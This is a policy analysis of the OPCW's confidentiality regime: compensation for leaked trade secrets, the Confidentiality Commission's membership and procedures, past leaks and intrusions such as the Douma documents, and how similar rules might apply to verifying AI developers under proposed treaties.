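British ministers took the risk of disclosure seriously. In a Commons debate on the Act (Hansard, 1995), the minister, Oppenheim, refused to promise that annual reports would give the total quantity of each declared chemical, because where only one company made a chemical, the total would reveal its output. He also thought the Convention might stop working properly if producers expected the government to breach their confidentiality. This explains a strict rule on disclosure, but a government promise to compensate companies for its failures would have given them another reason for confidence.

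### Whether anyone has claimed

It is unclear whether any company has ever brought a claim under the American act, or whether any prosecutor has charged an OPCW employee under either country's law. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) does not mention leaks, claims or prosecutions, although Oppenheim had suggested in 1995 that such reports might include the number of prosecutions. The report records five OPCW inspections in Britain in 2025, all completed "without incident or any unresolved issues", and its yearly figures add up to 227 inspections since 1997.

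The lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that no leaks have occurred. An American company that settled its complaint during the year of diplomacy would leave no court judgment. Others might never notice a leak, or might decide that a lawsuit would draw attention to the process they wanted to protect. The lack of cases does suggest that large, provable losses have been rare, but it also means that the American rules on proof and liability are largely untested.

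### Should the OPCW have to pay?

The best argument for paragraph 22 is that the OPCW could not afford to be liable for leaks. It is a small organisation that sees secrets from across the world's chemical industry, and one valuable process could be worth more than it spends in a year. Insurers would find the risk hard to price, because the OPCW does not know what most of the secrets are worth and companies would have good reason not to tell it. Member governments, including the victim's, would ultimately pay any damages, or the money would come out of funds for inspections. The threat of claims could also deter inspectors from collecting evidence they needed, for example if a host warned them that a particular photograph might cost the Organisation millions.

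The argument against the exemption is that the company never agreed to the risk. Its government joined the treaty and required it to admit inspectors, so the company bears the loss from a decision meant to benefit everyone. OTA, the United States Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that some risk to trade secrets was unavoidable in gathering enough information to verify the treaty, though companies could reduce it by preparing in advance. If the risk is unavoidable, it seems unfair to leave the loss with whichever company is unlucky. The exemption also weakens the OPCW's financial incentive to spend on security, although it still risks losing its hosts' cooperation.

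Exempting the OPCW from liability is reasonable only if someone else compensates the company. The company's own government is the obvious choice, since it chose to accept inspections and can spread the loss among taxpayers. The American act shows that a government can promise compensation without amending the Annex. Other countries could copy the right to compensation and the shift in the burden of proof without copying the sanctions, which few would have the economic power to enforce. They could also cap payments to limit the cost of claims in which a leak is hard to prove or disprove.

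## The Confidentiality Commission and its procedure

Under paragraph 23 of the Confidentiality Annex, disputes between a State Party and the OPCW over a breach go to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality (the Confidentiality Commission). The Commission is a subsidiary body of the Conference, not part of the Secretariat. It can establish facts, mediate and recommend a remedy, but it can almost never impose one.

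### The 20 members

Each State Party may nominate one of its citizens to the Confidentiality Commission. The governments in each of the OPCW's five regions pick four of their region's nominees, and the Conference appoints these 20. If a region cannot agree, the Conference votes on all of its nominees. Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, members should have competence, integrity and experience in a relevant field, such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry, data security or international law.

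Members serve for two years from 1 May and may serve three terms in a row. In 1998, Iran proposed changing the rule on terms. The Commission defended it because some regions might have few suitable candidates and because it wanted continuity, according to OPCW's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Commission* (1998). Members whose term ends during a case stay on until that case is over.

OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) names the members for the term from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2027:

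| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Africa | Ghalia Benziouche (Algeria), Christian Pout Bepi (Cameroon), Muriithi Micheni (Kenya), Mohamed Zerktouni (Morocco) |
| Asia | Zuo Qi (China), Hadi Farajvand (Iran), Akinaga Yoshida (Japan), Mohd Ishrin bin Mohd Ishak (Malaysia) |
| Eastern Europe | Eduard Klobouček (Czechia), Andrius Namavičius (Lithuania), Ioan Tudor (Romania), Anna Kogteva (Russia) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Sandra Moira Wilkinson (Argentina), Diego García González (Chile), Carlos Alvarez (Cuba), Isaac Morales (Mexico) |
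| Western European and other States | Christoph Vedder (Germany), Kieran Houlihan (Ireland), Paul van Rhijn (Netherlands), Nicholas Oldham (United Kingdom) |

Seven of the Commission's members were also on the OPCW's list for the previous term. The Commission has no American member, although the U.S. Senate's 1997 conditions tie part of the American contribution to the Commission's availability.

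Commission members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. They may not hold another OPCW office, have a financial relationship with the OPCW, or take direction from the Secretariat or any OPCW body other than the Conference. However, the rules do not exclude government employees, so a member's independence from their government depends largely on the member.

A member with a conflict of interest must declare it as soon as a dispute reaches the Commission. The Policy requires the member to stay out of the dispute, but the more detailed operating procedures let the Commission decide whether the member should withdraw completely or only from certain tasks. Nationality alone does not disqualify a member. The Commission confirmed in 1998 that a party could choose its own national for a conciliation or arbitration panel, because the aim was to form a panel that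 both sides accepted.

Members also sign a secrecy agreement with the Conference that has no time limit. Under the Annex, the agreements of Secretariat staff, who usually see far more secrets, last only five years after employment ends. The members' agreement could set a longer period because the Annex does not specify one for the Commission.

Every year the members elect a chair and four vice-chairs, one from each region, by consensus, and the position of chair rotates among the regions. The first chair was Laurraine Lotter of South Africa, and Kim Sung-Chul of South Korea followed in 1998. Nobody can hold the same post two years running, so a long case might have more than one chair.

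### Disputes the Commission can hear

The Commission has jurisdiction over three kinds of dispute:

- **A State Party and the OPCW** disagree over a breach of confidentiality. Either the State Party or the Director-General, on behalf of the OPCW, can start the case, and several States Parties can file together.
- **The Conference refers** some other dispute about confidentiality. In 1997 the Conference gave the Executive Council the power to do this too, so that a referral would not have to wait for a session of all the member governments.
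- **Two States Parties choose** the Commission to settle a dispute between them, for example if one accuses the other's ministry of leaking its declaration.

A government suspected of a leak could avoid the last route by refusing to take part. Its accuser could then ask the Council or the Conference to refer the dispute, since the Policy does not require both sides to consent to a referral.

Most cases before the Commission would probably follow an investigation by the Director-General, because the government that requested it is dissatisfied with the report or the investigation has stalled. A government that the Director-General holds responsible for a leak can also dispute that finding before the Commission.

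The route for stalled investigations is perhaps the most useful of these, because the Commission can look at the case afresh, without earlier decisions to defend. But it would often face the same obstacles as the Director-General in getting evidence from outside the OPCW.

### Companies cannot file a case

A company cannot use any of these routes, even when the leaked secret is its own. Its government decides whether to file, which remedy to request and whether to accept a settlement. A government might drop a strong complaint because it wants the OPCW's support on something else, or settle for better security in The Hague when the company wanted money.

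The company may still get a hearing. Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), the Commission can invite written or oral submissions from a third party with a substantial interest in the case. The rule does not define "third party", but the company that owns the leaked secret would be an obvious candidate. The Commission need not invite the company, however, and the company could not appeal or reject a settlement.

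Companies cannot file directly because the Convention creates obligations between governments and the OPCW, and because a company might use a case to find out what inspectors had learned about its competitors. Letting companies file with their government's consent would largely avoid the second problem, since the need-to-know rule would still apply to the evidence. Yet a company whose own government leaked its secrets would still have no one to bring its case, because no other State Party and no part of the OPCW would have a dispute with that government.

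### The registry

In the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997), the members recommended an independent registry to receive claims and keep the files. They argued that giving this work to the OPCW's legal adviser or another part of the Secretariat could create the appearance of a conflict of interest in disputes involving the Organisation.

They proposed the Permanent Court of Arbitration, also in The Hague. Governments founded it in 1899 to help settle international disputes. By April 2023 its staff had provided registry support in 615 proceedings, according to its *Response to the questionnaire* (2023). In the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997), the Conference appointed the Court's secretariat, the International Bureau, on condition that it agreed to follow the OPCW's confidentiality rules. The two organisations signed the Registry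 Agreement in 1998.

The Commission's members, not the Court, decide these cases, although they borrow some of the Court's procedural rules for conciliation and arbitration. The Court passes the claim to the other side, lists filings and hearings in a record book, keeps the originals of settlements and reports, and sends copies to the parties.

The registry also adds another set of people who may handle secrets. When the Commission reviewed a draft of the agreement in 1998, it therefore asked for:

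- a secure room to which the Court would hold the keys and codes;
- regular audits, carried out by one of the Commission's members with the Secretariat's help;
- disciplinary measures for Court staff who broke their secrecy agreements, including waiver of immunity;
- a way for a party to object to a particular member of the Court's staff seeing its information.

The request for the keys was sensible. If the OPCW could open the room, it could read its opponent's papers.

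### From claim to settlement

The current operating procedures date from 30 November 2022. OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) changed five rules, but only to update cross-references to match the paragraph numbers in the 2017 Policy. The rule on final reports, for example, now refers to paragraph 2.11 of the Policy instead of 3.5. Deadlines, powers and voting rules did not change, so the 2013 text still describes how a case would run.

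A case begins with a statement of claim, which goes through the registry unless the Conference has referred the dispute. The statement must identify the parties, describe the alleged failure to protect information, explain how the OPCW or the other side obtained that information, estimate any damage and state the remedy sought. The registry immediately sends it to the other side, which has 30 days to submit a defence.

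Meanwhile, the chair forwards the claim to all members and, after consulting the vice-chairs, recommends a timetable, a mediator if appropriate, and whether to hold a meeting. The recommendation takes effect unless at least 11 members object in time. This rule stops a few absent or reluctant members from delaying a case, and the Commission kept it when Iran questioned it in 1998. Eleven members can also demand a meeting that the chair has not recommended. Any meeting must be held within 21 days of the Commission receiving the defence.

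The chair must offer mediation within the same 21 days. The Policy suggests a committee of five members, normally one from each region, but the Commission pointed out in 1998 that the committee is optional, and the operating procedures let one or more members act as mediators. Fewer people would see the secrets with a single mediator, though a committee may more easily win the trust of governments from different regions.

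If both parties accept the proposed process, the mediator must meet them within 15 days. The mediator gathers information, asks what each party wants, and works out options for a settlement. The parties sign any agreement and submit it to the Commission within 20 days. The Commission checks that both parties have really agreed, certifies the agreement, and has the registry record it. The parties can settle only part of the dispute.

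### If mediation fails

The Commission can hold a fact-finding hearing without the parties' consent. Conciliation and arbitration both need agreement:

| Method | Must both sides agree? | Who runs it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Yes | One or more members | A certified settlement, if the parties reach one |
| Fact-finding | No | The whole Commission, a panel of five members, or an outside expert | A report with findings and recommendations |
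| Conciliation | Yes | A panel of five members; each side may nominate one | Proposed terms, then a report if the parties do not settle |
| Arbitration | Yes | A panel of five members; each side may nominate one | A decision |

In a fact-finding hearing, each side must prove the facts on which it relies. The Commission can require the parties to produce documents, but the procedures set no penalty for refusal. The Commission can also appoint independent experts. If an expert would see a party's confidential information, that party has seven days to reject the expert, and silence counts as consent.

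The Commission's strongest powers are over the Director-General, who must give it the report of any related investigation. The Commission can require the Director-General to open an investigation or to examine additional issues in a finished one. It can also order measures to preserve evidence, at an inspected site or elsewhere, and ask the Director-General to carry them out. These powers partly answer the objection that one person controls every investigation, although the Director-General would still gather the additional evidence.

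The Commission must issue a final report within 30 days of the end of a fact-finding or conciliation hearing. The report must state whether a breach occurred, who was responsible, how much damage it caused and what led to it. It must also recommend a remedy and ways to prevent similar breaches. The report may not contain confidential information, which goes in a classified annex. Copies go to the parties, and also to the Executive Council if the Commission considers the case grave or urgent enough.

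The members seek consensus on every decision. If they fail, the Policy requires two-thirds of all members, or 14 votes, while the operating procedures require only two-thirds of those present and voting. Ten votes would therefore be enough under the procedures if only the minimum of 14 members attended and all voted. In a close case, the losing side could argue that the report was invalid. The Policy probably prevails, since the procedures exist to carry it out, but the Conference approved both texts and should make them match.

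### Binding decisions

The final report is not binding. It sets a deadline for each party to tell the Commission whether it accepts the recommendations, and a party can reject them. The Commission may then refer the matter to the Conference, which can apply political pressure.

The Policy provides for a binding outcome only through arbitration by the Commission, which requires two States Parties to agree to it as a condition of bringing their dispute and to explicitly consent. The Policy does not mention arbitration between a State Party and the OPCW, the kind of dispute for which the Annex created the Commission.

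The operating procedures appear to go further. They allow arbitration whenever "the parties" have agreed to it, and require the panel to follow the Permanent Court of Arbitration's rules either for disputes between two States or for disputes involving international organisations and States. The reference to international organisations would have little purpose if the OPCW could never be a party.

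A government could therefore argue that the Conference meant to allow arbitration with the OPCW, because it approved the procedures several months after the Policy and has kept this reference since. The OPCW could reply that procedural rules cannot expand powers that the Policy grants only for disputes between States, and that the Conference kept that limit when it revised the Policy in 2017. The OPCW's reading seems slightly stronger, because the Policy is the parent document and addresses the point directly.

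The answer has limited importance because the OPCW would have to consent to arbitration even on the government's reading. A Director-General who expected to lose could decline, and the case would end in a non-binding report. The procedures also do not specify whether the Director-General could consent alone or would need the Council's approval. Arbitration would not remove the Annex's bar on holding the OPCW liable for leaks by its staff, so a panel that awarded damages against the OPCW would contradict the treaty.

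### A government disputes a finding of no breach

Suppose the inspector in the pesticide case had opened the process flow diagram twice to answer a colleague's question about the reactors, and the rival's government reported that its company had developed the new process independently. The Director-General would find no breach and exonerate the inspector.

The plant's owner does not believe this. Its government consults the Director-General for a month without resolving the dispute, then files a claim with the registry. It wants the Commission to find that the diagram leaked from The Hague, and wants the OPCW to return its copy and pay $20 million. It also asks for an order preserving the access logs.

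The Commission should have jurisdiction even though the Director-General has found no breach. The OPCW might first object that the Policy refers to disputes "arising from a breach". But the Policy also gives a dissatisfied government the right to ask for the Commission to meet, and the Commission's report must state whether a breach occurred. If the objection succeeded, the Director-General could block any case by rejecting the complaint.

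If the OPCW uses all of its 30 days to submit a defence, the chair has until day 51 to offer mediation. Mediation is the government's best chance of a quick result. Without admitting a leak, the OPCW could agree to return the diagram to the plant's safe, limit who sees the plant's other files and let an independent expert examine the logs. The owner might be unhappy with these terms but could not stop its government from signing.

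Without a settlement, the government has to prove its case at a hearing, and a log entry and a similar process abroad are not much evidence. The government should ask the Commission to make the Director-General investigate further, for instance by checking whether anyone copied the diagram and whether the colleague remembers asking the question. The Commission could also invite the rival's government to make a submission, but could not make that government search the rival's offices.

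Suppose the new inquiry finds that the inspector copied the diagram without permission, and the Commission concludes that the inspector leaked it and caused $8 million of damage. The government then has an official finding that contradicts the Director-General's report, along with recommendations to discipline the inspector and tighten access to files. The OPCW can reject all of them. It could choose to pay something, but its member governments would have to provide the money, and the Annex gives them a good reason to refuse.

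The finding could be more useful outside the Commission's proceedings. The Commission's report would help to meet the conditions for waiving the inspector's immunity, and it might help the company in a lawsuit against the rival if the court accepted it as evidence. The government has to weigh these benefits against the costs of the case. Under the procedures, the parties pay those costs, and the OPCW's general budget does not cover them.

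The inspector is not a party to the dispute but has more to lose than either party. The Director-General had cleared the inspector, and the Commission could now reach the opposite conclusion without having to hear the inspector's side. It can invite the inspector to make a submission as a third party, and in a case like this it should do so before naming anyone.

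## The record since 1997: leaks, investigations and cases brought to the Commission

The Confidentiality Commission has probably never had a case. In May 2016, the OPCW announced that the Commission, founded in 1997, "has yet to be called upon" to resolve a dispute. The announcement mentioned only mediation, but the chair must offer mediation in every case, so the statement likely covers all disputes.

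Later statements are less explicit. OPCW (2018) described the Commission as ready to do its job "if called upon", and Melono used the same words in May 2024. When the members met again in October 2025, OPCW listed the kinds of dispute they may consider but mentioned none that they had considered. OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that in November 2025 the Conference noted the Commission's report on that meeting and welcomed three new members. It does not mention a dispute either.

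No case had been brought to the Commission by May 2016, and there is no public sign of one between then and November 2025. A government could have filed one quietly, since the Commission's final report goes only to the parties unless the case is grave or urgent. But if it had, the Commission's 20 members and its registry would have known, and the Deputy Director-General would have had little reason to tell the members in 2024 that mock cases were essential for learning the procedures.

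There is little evidence for 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* is still incomplete, and its newest 25 entries, which run from mid-September to early November, include nothing from the Commission.

### Rehearsals

The Commission had met 27 times by the end of October 2025, about once a year. Members elect a chair, review their procedures, hear briefings from the Secretariat and work through invented disputes. In 2016 they practised what to do if two governments, or a government and the Secretariat, could not settle a disagreement over confidentiality. They ran another simulation in 2018.

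In a more ambitious exercise in May 2024, members worked through a mock case using conciliation and arbitration. Staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration helped them for the first time, 26 years after the Court agreed to act as the Commission's registry. The members also debated how the Commission could keep working in extraordinary circumstances, according to OPCW (2025).

A bitter dispute would be more likely to end up in a fact-finding hearing, which does not need both sides' consent. A mock case can test whether 21 days is long enough to arrange a meeting or whether members know how to handle a classified annex, but not whether a government would hand over real evidence about its own officials or whether the OPCW would accept a finding against itself.

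Governments do not seem to treat the Commission as urgent. Three seats became vacant for the term that began in May 2025. New members filled them on 13 June, 21 October and 27 October, two days before the annual meeting. The Commission could still have acted, since 14 members are enough to take decisions, but if a claim had arrived in early October, the African and Asian groups would probably each have been one member short.

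With no cases brought to the Commission, the rules change through internal review. The 2017 revision of the Policy on Confidentiality began with recommendations from the Office of Confidentiality and Security. According to the OPCW decision, the Director-General then set up a task force, which advised bringing the Policy into line with established practice and advances in information technology. No dispute had exposed a fault in the Commission's own procedure, which may be why its two voting rules still conflict.

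### What the Secretariat holds

Among the Director-General's yearly confidentiality reports to the Conference, OPCW's *Aplicación en 2009 del régimen por el que se rige el manejo* (2010), the Spanish version of the report for 2009, is unusually informative. It breaks down by classification level all the verification documents that the Secretariat had received since 1997:

| Level | Documents | Pages | Average pages per document |
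|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | 1,773 | 112,281 | 63 |
| OPCW PROTECTED | 1,249 | 67,656 | 54 |
| OPCW RESTRICTED | 1,410 | 33,101 | 23 |
| Not classified | 8,054 | 63,379 | 8 |
| Total | 12,486 | 276,417 | 22 |

About 35 per cent of the documents were classified, but they contained 77 per cent of the pages. The Secure Information Exchange System had a much higher share of classified documents.

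The table also shows that 40 per cent of the documents governments classified were HIGHLY PROTECTED, more than at either of the lower levels. This could reflect over-classification, with officials choosing the top marking to be safe, or it could be because the longest documents were detailed plans of weapons depots and destruction plants, which in those years they may well have been. The Director-General at the time thanked governments for sending fewer classified documents and pages, and asked them to reduce the number further because protecting the material took considerable resources.

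Some governments keep information classified for decades. Eight States Parties have declared chemical weapons since 1997, and one of them asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected. By July 2023 the Secretariat had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, including that country's. The OPCW still withheld the name in its annual report for 2024, referring only to "a State Party", although arms control researchers have long identified the country as South Korea.

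In 2009, Secretariat staff checked the whole security archive, about 28,000 registered documents, and found data-entry errors but nothing missing. A later check of 200 records found no notable problem. A security audit team spent five days in The Hague in March 2009 and concluded that the Secretariat was following recognised practice on its classified network.

The 2009 report also indicates how many people leave with knowledge of confidential information. At the end of the year, 164 headquarters staff were on the register of people with access to it. During the year the Secretariat told governments about 33 appointments to such posts and 39 departures. The Office of Confidentiality and Security checked that those who left had returned their documents or passed them to an authorised colleague. It could not check what they remembered, and the secrecy agreements of everyone who left that year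 had expired by the end of 2014.

### Lapses and breaches

The same report counted incidents over six years:

| Type of incident | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 31 | 35 | 27 | 32 | 31 | 36 |
| Security | 20 | 20 | 30 | 23 | 19 | 18 |

The security incidents in 2009 were mostly lost passes and lost or stolen equipment. Of the 36 confidentiality incidents, governments caused 29 by sending confidential material to the Secretariat in a way the Policy does not allow. Secretariat staff caused the other seven by not strictly following the handling procedures, and the Director-General reported that none of these amounted to a breach.

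Three of the governments' errors could have become disputes because the material concerned a country other than the one that sent it. The Secretariat informed the missions of every country involved and explained the correct procedure. No dispute reached the Commission that year.

After a 2008 incident involving an official document, the Director-General told the Office of Confidentiality and Security to review the responsible unit every three months. By mid-2009 the office was satisfied with the corrections.

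The breach counts for 2022 to 2024 are harder to interpret. The Secretariat may now count breaches differently, since in 2009 it found none among its own staff's lapses. Governments' handling errors fell from 25 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, but total breaches fell only from 26 to 23. At least 13 of the 2024 breaches must therefore have had another cause, such as mistakes by the Secretariat's own staff or contractors.

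A breach by the Secretariat is the kind a government would take to the Commission. The published figures show that the shortage of cases is not due to a lack of breaches, but they do not show how many of these breaches harmed a government, whether any government complained, or what happened to the people responsible.

### The attempted intrusion of 2018

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of wifi-hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters. The Netherlands expelled them and made the affair public that October. When they were stopped, the OPCW was dealing with two cases in which Russia had a strong interest, the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury and the attack in Douma.

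The attempt on the wifi network failed. Russian agents also snooped on the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland, which analyses samples for the OPCW, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, by the journalist Brian Whitaker. Russia secretly obtained a copy of the laboratory's report on samples from the Skripal case, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted the report at a news conference. Fernando Arias, who became Director-General in July 2018, later made a remark to the Executive Council that Whitaker took to be about this episode.

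The confidentiality rules apply to the two events differently. The duty in Article VII(6) covers information that governments receive from the OPCW in confidence, not information they steal. The officers in the car were spies, and the Netherlands treated them that way. It had police powers that the OPCW lacks and did not need a commission that could only recommend a remedy.

Lavrov's news conference looks much more like a breach by a State Party. The Director-General could have filed a claim against Russia without its consent, or Britain could have asked the Council to refer the matter, but neither seems to have done so. A claim would have taken months of procedure to establish what Lavrov had done on camera, and Russia could then have rejected the report.

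### The Douma documents

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a town near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, had questioned in an internal engineering assessment whether the gas cylinders found at the scene had fallen from an aircraft. The cylinders' origin mattered because only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft in the area.

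Henderson's assessment was dated 27 February 2019. Arias told governments that he first had an indication in March that an internal document might have left the Secretariat. In May the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, made up mostly of academics at British universities, published the assessment. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019) inferred that whoever took the document kept it for about two months before passing it on. Russia had sent the OPCW a nine-page critique of the official report on 26 April, about two weeks before the assessment was published, but the timing alone does not show that Russian officials had seen it. Other internal documents and emails came out later that year.

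The leak quickly led to an argument about Henderson's role. The Working Group had presented him as leading the investigation. Al-Bab concluded from Arias's briefing that Henderson had taken part without being an official member of the mission, and had clearly not led it. Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle, because outsiders could read one side's internal paper but not the files that would have put it in context.

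Arias ordered an inquiry into possible breaches of confidentiality and published its findings in February 2020. The investigators concluded that the assessment's author and a second former inspector, who had worked on the Douma mission, had broken their confidentiality obligations. Arias said the two were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Both men disputed this and said the Secretariat had dismissed legitimate scientific doubts.

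The inquiry could not settle that argument because it covered the handling of information, not the chemistry or the cylinders. The inspectors' motives affected how serious a breach was, but not whether they had committed one. Someone who leaked a document out of scientific conscience would be found in breach just as someone who sold it would, though their penalties could differ.

Both men had left the OPCW by the time Arias published the findings, so the organisation could impose only the mild penalties for former staff. Anyone contesting such a penalty would have to go to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, because the Commission does not hear disputes between the OPCW and its staff.

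A government could have brought the leak to the Commission, but the governments with the strongest legal grounds had little reason to. Syria had hosted the mission, so the papers presumably contained information from or about Syria. But the Syrian government denied responsibility for the attack, and the leaked documents helped its case. They also helped Russia, which had already presented people it described as witnesses from Douma to the press, with no regard for witness protection, as Whitaker points out. Governments that accepted the mission's findings wanted the story to end.

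The Conference or the Council could have referred the affair to the Commission. This was probably the best opportunity so far to do so, because the Director-General was judging a leak that embarrassed his own Secretariat, and an independent report on the confidentiality question might have carried more weight than one he had commissioned. But governments were deeply divided over Syria, so the referral would have become another contest over the Douma findings and drawn in the Commission's members, who are chosen by regional groups.

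### The break-in of December 2021

The day after the Conference ended its session in December 2021, more than 40 people stormed the OPCW's headquarters during a demonstration and got into the secure area. They wanted media attention for their political claims about the use of white phosphorus munitions. They damaged the building, frightened the staff and slightly injured a security officer.

Three months later, Arias told the Executive Council that confidential information from governments "remained protected" (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2022). He did not explain how the Secretariat had established this. He may have been right, since the intruders wanted publicity and were probably not looking for documents. But the assurance came from the organisation whose security had just failed, and governments with papers in the building had no independent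 account to check it against.

The Secretariat set aside €810,000 to strengthen the weakest points in the building and carried out a full risk assessment. Arias warned that further measures would need more money from governments. The Dutch authorities, who have a legal duty to protect the premises from outside, increased surveillance and began their own assessment. By the end of 2024 the OPCW had rebuilt the entrance area, but it was still revising its 2025 budget to pay for outstanding security work.

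The intrusion did not lead to a dispute that the Commission could have heard. The intruders were private individuals, so they were a matter for the Dutch police. A government would have had a claim against the OPCW only if it could show that someone had seen its information, and the Secretariat maintained that nobody had.

Cyberattacks are a more constant threat. The Office of Confidentiality and Security recorded many phishing and malware attacks in 2024, some sophisticated and aimed at particular staff members. That December the Secretariat finished moving its critical data to Citadel, a new on-premises network, and it also installed a tool to control privileged accounts. The internal auditors' main work that year covered contracts, purchasing, education grants and travel, and risk management, and none of their listed audits dealt directly with the classified systems.

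### Why nobody has filed

The 2009 archive check suggests that prevention works, as does the absence of any well-known case of a company losing a valuable process to an inspector. But the Secretariat itself counted 63 breaches between 2022 and 2024, so it is hard to believe that prevention has left the Commission nothing to do. If even a few of these breaches involved a government's secrets, that government had grounds for a complaint.

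A second possibility is that the Director-General's response is usually enough. In the 2008 incident, a unit made a mistake and its superiors monitored it until it improved. It is hard to see what a commission of 20 people would have added. The Douma inquiry is weaker support, because it ended the official investigation without persuading the people it blamed, who could not have taken their case to the Commission.

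Quiet diplomacy probably resolves most small cases. The only documented examples are the three misdirected transmissions in 2009. One government had mishandled information about another, a clear dispute between States Parties, yet a message from the Secretariat to each mission was apparently enough to settle it. A formal claim would have cost both sides money, exposed the information to more readers and soured relations over what was most likely a clerical error.

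It is harder to judge how many leaks go undetected, since they leave no record. The leaks of 2018 and 2019 came to light because someone published or quoted the material. A company that bought a rival's process data would keep it secret. Leaks are hardest to trace once information has reached a national government. By the end of 2009, only 98 of the 188 governments then bound by the Convention had ever told the Secretariat how they handled OPCW information. If a declaration had leaked from one of the other 90, investigators would have had to start by asking who was supposed to have it.

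Another reason governments may not file is that the remedy is weak. They do not publish their reasons for not filing, so the evidence is indirect, but the Spiez report is a useful test because the other explanations do not fit it. Prevention had failed, nobody needed to trace the leak because Lavrov had spoken in public, there was no investigation that could have satisfied the other governments, and quiet diplomacy could not undo a news conference. The most obvious remaining reason not to file is that a recommendation Russia could ignore was not worth the trouble, though some governments may also have wanted to avoid another confrontation.

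These explanations cover different cases. Routine errors are better handled informally, so it is no cause for concern that the Commission isn't used for them. The Commission can do little about leaks that a government commits or welcomes, because the party that would have to change its behaviour can refuse. The drafters had a third case in mind, in which the OPCW loses a company's secret and the company's government wants redress. Such cases seem to be rare, or at least rarely provable, and paragraph 22 of the Annex rules out holding the OPCW liable for what its staff leak.

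The Conference's minutes for November 2025 record in a single sentence that it considered and noted the Director-General's confidentiality report for 2024. At the same session China, Iran and Russia dissociated themselves from the OPCW's annual report, and the United States objected to a committee appointment and to Iran's election to the Executive Council. These delegations object openly, and if any of them believed that the Secretariat had leaked its secrets and covered it up, the confidentiality report would have been an obvious place to say so.

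Governments could replace much of this inference with facts by asking the Director-General to publish, every year, how many allegations of breach came from governments, how many led to a full investigation, and how many ended with the complaining government satisfied. Publishing these figures would take very little effort and reveal no secrets. A run of years with no allegations would support the view that prevention works. If governments made several allegations, none was satisfied with the outcome, and still none brought a claim, that would suggest the Commission's remedy is the problem.

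## Applying these rules to data from AI developers

As of December 2026, no international organisation appears to collect confidential data from AI developers under an AI treaty. Governments have created bodies to study and discuss AI, but none has inspectors.

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue in August 2025. The panel assesses what researchers know about AI, and the dialogue lets governments coordinate their policies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) describes the organization's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance, and mentions no power to demand data from companies. GPPi's *Global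 AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI the first binding international AI treaty, but the treaty leaves supervision to each country.

Some governments want to go further. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards for the most advanced models and "enable verification". The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). That week President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments to start discussing a common framework for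 managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

Governments and companies have made smaller voluntary commitments. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Somebody will have to decide which results are sensitive, and a classification system would provide the rules for doing so. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

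The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The consultant Paul Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects them to exchange best practices for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Countries can exchange testing methods without exchanging any company's results. Even friendly governments had not settled what to share by February 2026, when the network of national AI institutes still had to discuss which information from evaluations its members should pass on (MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026)).

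### What the treaty drafts do about secrets

Researchers have written fuller proposals than governments have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the plan's drawbacks, but accept them because they consider the alternative much worse.

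The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a related draft treaty. Article X would let a proposed agency, the ISIA, inspect suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with the inspected state's sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. The agency's intelligence division must "take precautions" to protect commercial and state secrets. Article IX would also place the agency's auditors permanently inside some high-risk organisations, and asks that their reports keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

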